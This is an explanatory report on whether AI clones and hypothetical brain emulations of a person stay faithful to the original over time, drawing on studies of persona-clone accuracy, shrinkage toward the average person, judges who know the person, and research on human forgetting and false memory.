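# Whether a copy of a person can stay faithful to the original as the two diverge

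## What kinds of copy are there, and what would it mean for one to stay faithful?

A copy of a person is anything built to think, answer or act like a particular human being, whom this report calls the original. The literature deals with two kinds. AI clones, which already exist, are language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) that a company or research group has adapted to one person's interviews, survey answers, writings or messages. Brain emulations are hypothetical copies that would reproduce the workings of the original's whole brain in a computer. Philosophers discuss them because they raise the question of what happens to a copy that starts out exact.

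With either kind, the original may go on living after the copying. People forget things, learn things and change their minds, while the copy stays the same or changes in its own way. Divergence is the growing difference between the two, whichever one changes. Drift is change in either one from its own state on the day of copying. Some people already talk with AI clones that imitate dead relatives, and researchers have proposed clones that would predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. So it matters whether a copy that once matched its original still does.

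### AI clones and brain emulations

Many papers call an AI clone a "digital twin". *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues) uses "digital duplicate" and claims only that such a model can, depending on its training, reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology, values and way of communicating. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) describes a working example, LuFlot, as a conversational tool based on the works of the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Its users include his students.

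Builders have three ways to turn a general language model into a clone of one person, and they often combine them. The simplest is to put records of the person into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. These may be a whole interview or a short summary of the person's traits. When there is too much material for the prompt, the builder keeps the records in a searchable store, and for each question a retrieval step fetches the passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. The third way is fine-tuning, in which the builder trains the model further on the person's own text, adjusting its internal parameters so that it writes more like that person. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) describe fine-tuning as the way to capture tone, style and preferences, and retrieval as the way to tie answers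 to what the records contain.

Some systems also keep revising their profile of a user. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys programs that do this using corrections, ratings, and hints such as how quickly the user responds. A frozen copy is a clone that receives no new information about the original after its builder finishes it.

An AI clone, whatever the method used to build it, is an inference from a record of what the person said and did. The model extends the patterns in that record to questions the person never answered. Annoni and colleagues point out that when the record has a gap, the model either responds that it lacks the information or relies on its general training. They imagine a user asking a clone of the British philosopher Derek Parfit where Parfit most liked to take photographs. If nothing in the records bears on this, the clone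 may give a plausible guess that has nothing to do with Parfit.

A brain emulation would be built from a brain scan rather than from questionnaires. The scan would map the brain's cells and their connections in enough detail for a computer to run them, so the emulation would have even the beliefs that the person had never told anyone. If very recent memories depend on ongoing electrical activity, though, a scan of the brain's structure might miss memories of the last moments before it. Once running, the emulation would have experiences, form memories and change its mind as people do. Human brain emulation remains almost entirely theoretical, but researchers have simulated the nervous systems of a few animals, such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, to varying degrees.

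*From AI SIM to AI twinning* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, 2026) places digital representations of people on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. Today's clones belong near the imitation end, and a successful brain emulation would belong near the replication end. But a more sophisticated copy may not stay closer to the original. An AI clone starts with errors and, if frozen, stays the same while the original changes. An emulation would start with hardly any errors, but it and the original would both change from then on.

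"The same" can mean exactly alike or one and the same thing, and people often confuse the two when arguing about copies. Annoni and colleagues borrow an illustration from Parfit. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike but are still two balls, while a white ball painted red looks different but is still the same ball. Philosophers call this second kind of sameness numerical identity. Fidelity concerns likeness, and even perfect likeness would not settle whether the copy *is* the original, which is a question for theories of personal identity.

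### The digital-twin metaphor

The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 at NASA, for simulations that mirror the life of a particular aircraft or spacecraft. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), part of a study by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, defines a digital twin as a virtual model that mimics a system, predicts its behaviour, informs decisions about it and is "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin". The updating is essential because the physical thing changes. A perfect model of an engine as it left the factory will still predict the behaviour of a new engine after thousands of hours of flight have worn the real one. Annoni and colleagues therefore count a car's dashboard display, which follows the sensors, as a digital twin, but not a static three-dimensional model of the car, however precise its geometry.

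They object to the personal version because people change over time, while a language model stays as it is once its training ends. The supposed twin is therefore a snapshot, and they ask, "Which version of a person is it supposed to reflect?" *The Copy and the Guru* (om.co, 2026) is blunter, calling the digital twin "a monument to a self that stopped growing". Its complaint is about public figures who have finished developing and now only distribute themselves, though a frozen copy might serve someone like that quite well.

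The engineers are more lenient than their critics about how continuous the stream has to be. The National Academies accept twins that engineers update after each flight, or that doctors update after each scan of a cancer patient. A clone updated with a new interview every few months might therefore meet this requirement, so the objection applies mainly to copies that are never updated. Less obviously, it also applies to brain emulations. An emulation that was exact on the first day but received nothing further from its original would not be a digital twin in the engineers' sense.

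In the engineering definition, data flow from the engine to the model, and the model's output also drives changes to the engine. This second part applies poorly to people. The equivalent would be a clone that advises its original. If the two agreed after a year of this advice, their agreement alone wouldn't show whether the clone had tracked the person or the person had moved towards the clone.

Annoni and colleagues also offer three charitable readings of what "twin" could mean for a person, each stricter than the last. On the behaviourist reading, the clone only has to produce answers that the person, or people who know the person well, would recognise as theirs in style and substance. It need not reproduce the exact answer the person would give on a particular afternoon, since that depends on their physical state and recent conversations. They propose testing this by having judges who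 know the person try to tell real messages from generated ones, and they cite such an experiment with a model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They report that experts and readers of a philosophy blog could reliably pick out the real Dennett. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, cites the same experiment for the opposite result, so neither account is safe to rely on. Broader evidence favours the critics. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with their clones on 164 outcomes and found the clones "underwhelming" overall.

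On the representational reading, the clone must also have access to the facts, memories and experiences behind the person's answers, and must act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. Current clones fall well short. Text leaves out tone of voice, gesture and every thought the person kept private, and builders tend to need separate versions for separate roles. Annoni and colleagues also want the clone to give the right answers for the right reasons. A clone might predict that Parfit enjoyed photography because many people of his background do. But if he came to love it on repeated trips to Venice, the memory of Venice should produce the answer. The reasons matter to how long a copy will last, because anyone who knows why a person holds a view can work out what will happen to the view when the reason goes, and a correlation doesn't help with that.

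On the phenomenal reading, the clone must also have first-person experiences that resemble the original's. Annoni and colleagues think it almost certain that current language models have no experiences, and they conclude that personal clones fail on every reading.

A reasonable reply draws on engineering. Willcox and Segundo, in *The role of computational science in digital twins*, write that an exact replica is "not always necessary or desirable". A twin should be fit for its purpose, with its builders choosing the level of detail and the frequency of updates to suit the decision at hand. By that standard, a clone that drafts routine emails needs only to sound right, and its lack of any record of Venice does no harm. Annoni and colleagues would object because, in their view, dividing a person into tasks gives up the coherent self that the word "twin" conveys. They may well be right about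 the word, but someone who wants a useful stand-in can drop it and keep the engineers' standard, provided they keep all of it, including the frequency of updates. A clone that answers questions of conscience or money will need fresher data than one that drafts emails.

### Past person, present person and considered judgment

Fidelity is how closely the copy's answers and choices match the original's. This definition must also specify which version of the original to compare, because a person may answer differently at 40 and at 50, and might give yet another answer after careful thought. A copy can be faithful to the past person, as they were on the day of copying, to the present person, as they are now, or to the person's considered judgment, which is what they would conclude after reflection with full information.

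Suppose that Ruth, at 40, is a practising Catholic who gives a tenth of her income to her parish and refuses all debt on principle. A firm interviews her at length, builds an AI clone of her and never updates it. Assume, generously, that the clone is perfect on that day. Over the next ten years Ruth loses her faith, stops giving, and comes to think that people should spend their money while they have their health. At 50 she receives a bonus, and her accountant asks the clone three questions.

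Ruth at 50 has not thought two things through. She stopped giving because giving had always meant the church, but if she reflected on it she would want to support the hospice that nursed her mother. She is also keen to borrow for a holiday flat, but she has not read the loan agreement, under which the interest rate triples after two years.

| Question | Past person (Ruth at 40) | Present person (Ruth at 50) | Considered judgment |
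|---|---|---|---|
| Where should a tenth of the bonus go? | To the parish | Into her own spending | To the hospice |
| Should she take the loan for the flat? | No | Yes | No |
| Should she sell her mother's piano? | No | No | No |

The clone gives the answers in the column for Ruth at 40. It matches the past person on all three questions and the present person only on the piano. Judged by her considered judgment, it gets two right, which is more than Ruth gets right at 50. That is little reason to let the clone overrule her, because it is right about the loan by luck. Her considered judgment rejects this particular contract, while the clone rejects all debt and would refuse the loan even at a fair rate.

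Suppose instead that the copy is a brain emulation that began at 40 and has since lived ten years of its own. It may also have lost its faith, through different experiences, or become more devout. If it now agrees with Ruth about the parish, the two happen to have reached the same view separately, which is little reason to expect them to agree on the next question. The emulation would also have its own considered judgment to be true to, unlike a frozen clone.

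Most proposals for personal AI advisers aim to match the present person. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, propose a "digital ethical twin" called iSAGE, a language model fine-tuned on a person's reflections, messages and past decisions, which would follow their values as these evolve. They criticise earlier designs because advice based on a fixed list of values becomes outdated as the person's values change. Part of their argument also raises a problem for considered judgment. They argue that people often form a value partly by making a choice, rather than having the value first and then applying it. If so, there may be no fact yet about what Ruth would conclude about the hospice, and the last column of the table, which is easy to fill in for an invented woman, may have blanks for a real one.

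Lang comes nearest to a working version of considered judgment. He imagines an adviser that would model both the user's present self and their aspirational self, the person they wish to be, and choose advice that narrows the gap. The aspirational self is in some respects a poor substitute for considered judgment. It may be incomplete, romanticised or contradictory, it changes over time, and a person can aspire to something because of a false belief. Its advantage is that one can ask people about it.

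Lang calls the choice between past and present values the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever the user holds now. Suppose the clone tells Ruth she believes in giving to the parish, and she denies it. On Lang's analysis, the clone may have been wrong about her, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value but disown it because living up to it has become expensive. "I never thought that" suggests an error in the clone, and "I no longer think that" suggests a change in Ruth, but someone making excuses can say either. An adviser that always holds to the record will miss a real loss of faith, and one that always defers to what she says today will accept every lapse. Lang rejects both as general rules and wants the adviser to reason the matter out with the user, which is possible only if the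 user is available.

Even "the present person" is therefore less definite than it sounds, since what Ruth says today may not match what she has said all year. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected to Lang that an adviser with perfect recall could talk a user out of a sincere change of mind by citing 132 earlier occasions when they felt differently. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts this description but sees no fault in it, because overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, whether it comes from an adviser, thirty friends and relatives, or one's own diary. That seems right for a person in a bad week, but wrong for Ruth in the year after she leaves the church, when the record contradicts her because nearly every entry dates from before she changed.

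## How closely does an AI clone match the person on the day it is made?

Ruth's clone was assumed to be perfect on its first day. Real clones get some answers wrong from the start, so anyone who later finds a clone and its original disagreeing needs to know how much they disagreed at first. If Ruth's clone answered a question about debt differently from her in its first week, the same disagreement ten years later is no evidence that she has changed.

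*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement, based on 1,052 American adults. Each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered the participant's life story, family and work, and their views on subjects such as race and policing. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a 44-question test of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

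To make each clone, the researchers put a person's interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They used GPT-4o at first and have since revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They scored each clone against the person's first round of answers, given soon after the interview, so the two had little time to diverge.

### What "85% as accurate" means

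The second round was necessary because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Someone may say in June that the government spends about the right amount on roads and in July that it spends too little, without having changed their mind. Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again later. Normalised accuracy is the clone's accuracy divided by that rate.

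In the first version of the study, the clones gave the same answer as their originals on 68.85% of the survey questions. The originals repeated 81.25% of their answers two weeks later. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives 0.85, so the headline result was that the clones matched people 85% as accurately as people matched themselves.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on personality clones, points out that the 85% figure covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. It does not mean that a clone reproduces 85% of a personality. A clone that had only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same measure, though those four facts do not make up 71% of a person. The ratio can also exceed 1. When asked whether the participant's mother had worked while they were growing up, the clones matched the participant's first answer 97% of the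 time and scored 1.05, because participants contradicted their own earlier answer more often than the clones did.

The average also mixes very different questions. The GPT-4o clones got marital status right 97% of the time, but they matched their originals less than half the time on each question about whether most people are fair, helpful or trustworthy. Those questions are much closer than marital status to what most of us mean by personality.

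The current version gives the following results. The clones in the "interview and surveys" column also had the person's other answers from the study, but not the answers they had to predict.

| Task | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and surveys | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey: same answer | 60.4% | 69.4% | about 72% | 79.5% |
| Big Five traits: correlation with the person's scores | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
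| Economic games: average error on a scale from 0 to 1 (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On the survey, a demographic stereotype falls about 19 points short of the person's own consistency, and the interview makes up 9 of them. In the games, the interview makes up none of the gap. A clone built from a two-hour interview has an error of 0.28, the same as predicting the average choice for everybody. This is partly because the clones favour choices that maximise earnings more than real people do. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The games result, in the last row, is the most discouraging one and the most relevant to Ruth's accountant, who wants to know what she would do with a bonus.

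A longer interview might not help much. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, agreement on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. By their count, the full interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For the remaining half, the clone has to rely on general expectations about people like the interviewee, which it can form from a few facts.

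The newer model's advantage was also smaller than the raw scores suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the participants on about four more questions in every hundred than GPT-4o did. But GPT-4o's answers vary more from one run to the next, and once the researchers corrected for inconsistency in both people and models, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey. So the newer model seems to give steadier answers rather than get more information about the person from the same interview.

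None of these figures measures how closely a clone will match the person in ten years. Park and colleagues retested people after two weeks, when few attitudes should have changed, so the retest mostly measures inconsistency in people's answers, not real changes of mind. On 108 of the 131 questions they could compare, their participants' answers were more consistent over two weeks than answers in the survey's own long-term panels, which question the same people every two years.

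Normalised accuracy could hide divergence if someone applied it carelessly over a longer period. Suppose that after ten years a woman gives the same answers as before to only 60% of the questions, and her frozen clone matches her new answers on 54%. Dividing 54 by 60 gives 0.90, which is higher than the clones scored on the first day, although this clone is now wrong about her nearly half the time. The score is high because her changes of mind have lowered the denominator. A measure of fidelity to the present person should instead divide by her consistency over a couple of weeks now. If that is 80%, the clone scores 0.68.

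### How accuracy can be high while individuality is missed

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for making and testing clones. In early 2025, they asked 2,058 Americans over 500 questions. These covered personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, and included classic experiments on biased judgment. Two weeks after the third round of questions, they repeated the experiments and a set of shopping choices. Participants' answers matched their earlier ones with an accuracy of 81.72%.

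That is close to the 81.25% in the first version of the interview study, but the two figures measure different things. Park and colleagues counted only identical answers on the General Social Survey, while Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer one point away from the original's scores 0.83, and one three points away scores 0.5. Partial credit makes sense for scales, but it makes high scores much easier to get.

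*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared clones with their originals on 164 outcomes and found the clones underwhelming. The researchers went back to the people in the Twin-2K-500 dataset, and 1,784 of them took part in 19 new sub-studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation. The team preregistered these studies, publishing the outcomes it would measure before it had the data. The clones, which ran on GPT-4.1 with each person's complete record in the prompt, then answered the same questions.

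| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person, and random answers score 0.629. Giving the model the full record instead of 14 demographic facts makes so little difference that it could easily be chance.

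The last column does show a benefit from the full record. For each question, the researchers compare everyone's answers with their clones' answers. The correlation is 1 if the clones' answers rise and fall exactly in step with the people's, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The clones score 0.197, so they capture only a little of how people differ from one another.

Clones can have good accuracy but poor correlation. Suppose Ruth and two neighbours rate how much they dislike debt on a scale from 1 to 7, and they answer 6, 4 and 2. One company's clones all answer 4, so they are off by two points, zero and two, for an accuracy of 0.78. Another company's clones answer 7, 6 and 4, so they are off by one point, two and two, for an accuracy of only 0.72. But the second company's clones put the three women in the right order, with a correlation of 0.98. The first company's clones show no difference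 between the women, yet a buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose them.

Park and colleagues' results for the GPT-4o clones show the same pattern on real survey questions. When asked whether the participant would approve of a police officer striking a man who was being vulgar and obscene to the officer, the clones were right 94% of the time, as often as people repeated their own answers, but the correlation was −0.01. When nearly everybody gives the same answer, a clone can score very well by giving it too, but it will be wrong about the people who disagree. On the question that asks people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, the clones chose the right point only 55% of the time, but the correlation was 0.84. They were often off by about a point, but they still largely distinguished the more liberal participants from the more conservative ones.

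For a copy of one particular person, the second kind of success matters more. A clone of Ruth is useful for predicting how she differs from other people of her age and background, such as her refusal to borrow. Her disapproval of police officers hitting people for swearing can be predicted without a clone. But correlation can be perfect even when every answer is wrong, as it could be if every clone were two points too trusting. It makes sense to ask for accuracy as well as correlation, along with the score of a clone that has only demographic facts.

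The two teams also calculated their correlations differently. Peng and colleagues compared different people on the same question, whereas Park and colleagues' trait correlations compare one person's scores across different personality traits. A high correlation is easier to reach the second way, because most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, and a clone given no information about the person can reproduce that pattern. This probably explains much of why clones given only demographic facts reach 0.73 on personality. Comparing that figure with the 0.197 therefore doesn't show that one team's clones were four times better.

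### Shrinkage towards the average person

Many of the clones' errors are in the same direction. In 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured, the clones' answers varied less than people's. The clones' answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of their own originals (0.252). They were closer still to the answers of clones that had only the demographic facts (0.132).

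Peng and colleagues explain this in terms of a prior, which is an estimate made before seeing any evidence. The language model's prior is how people in general would answer. The personal record moves the answer in the right direction, but not far enough. If Ruth's dislike of debt is a 7 and the typical answer is a 4, her clone might answer 5. The error is small when the original is close to average and largest when they are unusual. Accordingly, the clones did better for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They would probably misjudge a woman who gives a tenth of her income to her parish. The clones also did better for people with more education and higher incomes.

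Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found something similar with Facebook posts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, they gave four models (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) people's posts and had each model fill in a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote them. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts did not systematically reduce the error. The models did best with people who scored near the middle of a trait. For people at the high and low ends, the models' answers often stayed near the middle, or were good at one end and poor at the other.

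The researchers also gave the models a person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 then filled in the test fairly consistently, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. So GPT-4 could portray a personality that was described to it, but did poorly at inferring one from Facebook posts. These models are now old, and people may not reveal much about their neuroticism on Facebook, so the result is stronger evidence against clones made from social media than against clones in general.

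Researchers don't yet know how far a better record and a newer model can overcome shrinkage. In the revised version of their study, Park and colleagues ran Peng's comparison on their own participants with Claude Opus 5.5. As Peng and colleagues had found, clones given only demographic facts agreed more often with a model that had no information about the person (75% of the survey questions) than with the person (61%). When the prompt included the interview and the survey answers, the clones agreed with the person on 73% of the questions and with the uninformed model on 64%. Their answers had 87% of the spread of people's answers, up from 70% with demographics alone.

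However, these clones' attitudes still followed their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between ideology and attitudes on other questions was 0.38 among the clones, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. Real people hold unusual combinations of views more often than their clones do, so the clones also lose some of what is particular to each person.

The newer model can't be the whole reason for the better result. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, and the best correlation from any configuration was 0.232. The questions probably account for more of the difference. Park and colleagues' clones predicted survey answers from an interview about the person's life and from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues set tasks that were mostly new to both the people and the clones, which is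 closer to what a clone would face if it had to answer for someone in a situation nobody foresaw.

Peng and colleagues objected that outsiders couldn't tell how far the transcripts in the original interview study already contained the survey answers. To partly address this in the revision, the researchers compared every interview question with every survey question, 54,694 pairs in total, and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. But they have not released the interviews, for privacy reasons. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

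A German study found much stronger correlations, and the choice of questions again seems to affect the results. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) made clones of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They built each clone from up to 766 of the person's answers in the 2023 round and tested it on 183 others from the same round. They used three downloadable models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8% with partial credit, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, 0.59, three times Peng's figure. Without any personal data, Qwen 3 scored 65 to 66%. On average, the answers of Qwen 3's clones also varied almost exactly as much as those of the real respondents, so shrinkage doesn't always occur.

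Kinzinger and Hartmann think each answer in the German records contains more information specific to the individual than an answer in Twin-2K-500 does. They may be right, but only 3.8% of their test questions, about seven out of 183, concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most of the rest were about migration, housing, work and income. A model that has hundreds of facts about a man's job and household can infer a good deal more about his circumstances. That is a real achievement for the market researchers the study is meant for, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could predict his views on euthanasia.

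The study also shows that builders can introduce avoidable errors by summarizing a person's answers. When the full record was available, clones with the raw answers in the prompt were more accurate than clones with a written summary, for every model. One respondent had chosen "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed, which lost the strength of her answer.

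### Judges who know the person

Surveys leave out how a person sounds, and they compare answers with a record rather than with what anyone knows about the person. Another method is to have human judges compare real and generated answers. The best-known early attempt is the Dennett experiment, in which Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writings and put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. Annoni and colleagues and Lang cite the experiment for opposite results. For each question, judges tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set that included four from the model, so a guess would be right one time in five. Experts on Dennett's work were right about half the time, and readers of philosophy blogs did about as well.

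Both accounts are therefore partly right. The experts did far better than chance, but they mistook a machine's answer for Dennett's about half the time, and the researchers had expected them to be right on 80% of the questions. Dennett was an unusually favourable case because he had published for decades on the subjects of the questions. The judges also knew his work, which is different from knowing him personally.

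In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked a volunteer's friends and some strangers to tell the volunteer's replies from those of several AI clones. They made the clones from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages, over 72,000 in all, using a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned some clones on the messages, had others retrieve relevant messages from a store, and combined both methods in the rest. For each prompt, the judges saw the real reply mixed in with the clones' replies and ranked them by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Half of the 60 prompts were everyday chat and half asked for opinions. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a basic profile.

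The strangers ranked one clone's replies significantly above the volunteer's own. The friends ranked the real replies first more often than any clone's, and the difference from the best clone was unlikely to be due to chance. A clone can therefore seem convincing to a client or a new colleague while a friend would notice that something is off. The friends' rankings are more trustworthy here, since a stranger can only judge whether a reply sounds like it came from a real person.

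Fine-tuning mainly helped with everyday chat, where short, informal phrasing matters, and retrieval mainly helped with opinions. The clones that combined them did best. Asked whether big cities or small ones appealed more, the volunteer chose big cities, for the people one meets there. One of the clones that had not been fine-tuned also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. The judges ranked it last. Its preference matched the volunteer's, but the qualification turned the answer into one that almost anyone might give.

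The test used one volunteer, twelve judges and a small model, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a clone would fool someone's friends in general. A larger model might do better. The test also used single replies, so it would not detect a clone that loses its persona in a long conversation.

Guo and colleagues also tested how far back the records should go. They gave their strongest kind of clone the most recent year of messages, then the most recent two, and so on up to ten. The replies came closer to the volunteer's actual wording until the records covered about eight years, then moved slightly away from it. They suggest that the oldest messages may introduce habits the volunteer no longer has. The evidence for this is thin, because the decline was small and they measured it by overlap in wording, without asking the friends. A result from one volunteer also doesn't establish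 eight years as a rule for other people.

Still, it is unclear which date a clone made from years of messages should match. A clone made from an interview can be faithful to the person as they were that day, but the messages come from many dates. If a clone had been built from Ruth's messages a year after she left the church, it might have told people on its first day that she still gives to the parish.

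## What happens to the memories the two once shared?

An AI clone built from ten years of someone's messages draws on a fixed record, while the person's own memory of those years keeps changing. So a copy and its original can diverge even if neither changes their mind about anything. An AI clone can also lose or invent memories in ways that people don't. A brain emulation would forget in much the same way as its original, but it wouldn't forget the same things.

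### How people forget

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, made the first rigorous measurements of forgetting in 1879 and 1880, testing only himself. He learned rows of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and then timed how long he took to relearn them. He measured "savings", the proportion of the original effort saved the second time. If someone needs 25 readings to learn a list and 20 to relearn it the next day, the savings are 5 out of 25, or 20%. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) proves that savings don't depend on how well the person originally learned the material.

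In 1885 Ebbinghaus summarised his results in a formula, in which Q is savings as a fraction and t is the number of minutes since learning:

Q(t) = 1.84 / [(log₁₀ t)^1.25 + 1.84]

Ebbinghaus's formula for forgetting gives retention of 0.57 after 20 minutes, 0.30 after a day and 0.21 after 31 days, so slightly more is lost in the first 20 minutes than in the rest of the month. He offered the formula only as shorthand for his own results and said he couldn't tell whether it would fit anyone else.

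Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros, then aged 22, as the subject. He spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. Relearning a list took him 47% fewer repetitions than first learning it after a gap of 20 minutes, and 32% fewer after a day, close to Ebbinghaus's results. After 31 days the saving was only 4%, compared with 21% for Ebbinghaus and 26% and 20% for two people in an earlier German replication. Dros had learned all the lists for the longest interval early on, when learning took him less time, but correcting for this raises his figure only to about 14%. All four people forgot quickly at first and then more slowly, but they differed considerably in how much they retained after a month.

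Forgetting starts when a person learns something, regardless of when she is copied. On the day of a brain scan, Ruth would be losing her memories of school slowly and those of last week's conversations quickly. So she and her emulation would at first differ mostly over recent and trivial things.

Remembering nonsense syllables is unlike remembering a life, so a few psychologists have tested themselves on their own diaries instead. The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar recorded an event every day for six years, then spent several months trying to recall them. According to Mempowered, a popular website on memory, he noted who was involved, what happened, where and when, so he could use one of these details as a cue for the others. The date was the least useful cue. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, Storms (2024) tested himself on 2,691 diary notes from 24 years, none of which he had reread.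 He remembered less than two thirds of the events. He dated only 2% of them correctly and was wrong by about a year and a half on average.

Both men studied only themselves, but a larger study shows which parts of a memory fade first. In *Retention of autobiographical memories* (2009), 878 people each recorded one recent event on a website and answered questions about it between 2 and 46 days later. They forgot the details faster than they forgot what had happened or when. A person may therefore remember for years that a family argument happened but soon forget the exact words, which a clone made from messages would have.

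Memories of dramatic events fade too. Flashbulb memories are vivid recollections of emotional events, such as hearing shocking news. People report them in such detail that they seem like photographs, according to *Visual memory*, a review of research. The psychologist William Hirst and colleagues asked Americans how they had learned of the attacks of 11 September 2001, first soon afterwards and then three more times over the next ten years. According to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, people forgot many of these details in the first three years and few after that, yet they stayed confident in their memories. They also made mistakes about the attacks themselves, but news coverage and conversation tended to correct those. Mistakes about personal details, such as where someone was standing when they heard the news, are likely to last because news reports don't cover them. An original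 who disagrees with a copy about the past may therefore feel certain and still be wrong.

### How recalling a memory can change it

Since Frederic Bartlett's work in the 1930s, many psychologists have described remembering as reconstruction, in which a person rebuilds the event each time with help from their present attitudes and expectations. The neuroscientist Requarth (2026) explains for general readers how this might work in the brain. During an event, the hippocampus binds the sights, sounds, place and feelings into one pattern. Over the following hours and days, the brain replays and strengthens this pattern (consolidation). Recalling the event reactivates part of the pattern, and the brain then has to store it again (reconsolidation). The person's current mood or a similar memory can get mixed in at this stage. The brain keeps no separate master version, so the next recall starts from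 the altered one.

Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist best known for research on false memories, told Requarth that her house burned down when she was in high school and a magazine published photographs of the fire. She has looked at them repeatedly, and she says that her memories now contain only what is in the pictures. Someone who often consulted a clone about their own past might similarly come to remember mainly what the records cover.

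People can also come to remember things that never happened. In Loftus's "lost in the mall" experiment, participants read a made-up story about getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, mixed in with real family stories. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that 25% of participants in the original study developed a false memory of the event, as did 35% in a larger recent replication. It also cites a combined analysis of eight such studies with 423 participants, in which the rate was 30.4%. The rate rose to 46.1% when the experimenters asked participants to imagine the event, showed them no photograph, and included details from the participants' own lives, which a clone's records are full of.

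### What an AI clone keeps, loses and invents

An AI clone that retrieves passages from stored text doesn't forget gradually. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built one from 434,085 messages that their lead author exchanged on six platforms between 2013 and 2024. In such a store, a message from 2013 stays as complete as one from 2024. But the store contains only what people typed, not what they said aloud.

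In the tests, a friend or colleague of the author chatted with him and the clone at once and tried to tell which was which. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to distinguish from guessing. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to stop a runaway train. Wellyanto and colleagues chose this format partly to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have made the game too easy. The clone's good performance therefore shows little about how well it knew the past that the author shared with the other players.

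Complete storage doesn't guarantee that the right passage reaches the model. In *CloneMem*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested clones on the diaries, posts and messages of ten invented people, covering one to three years each. Many questions required several pieces of evidence. Even the best system, fetching 20 items per question, found something for every necessary piece only about a third of the time. So a clone may answer as if an event never happened even though it is in the clone's records. As in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, the original text often worked better than summaries. The models were small and already dated, and language models had written the diaries, so real records could give different results.

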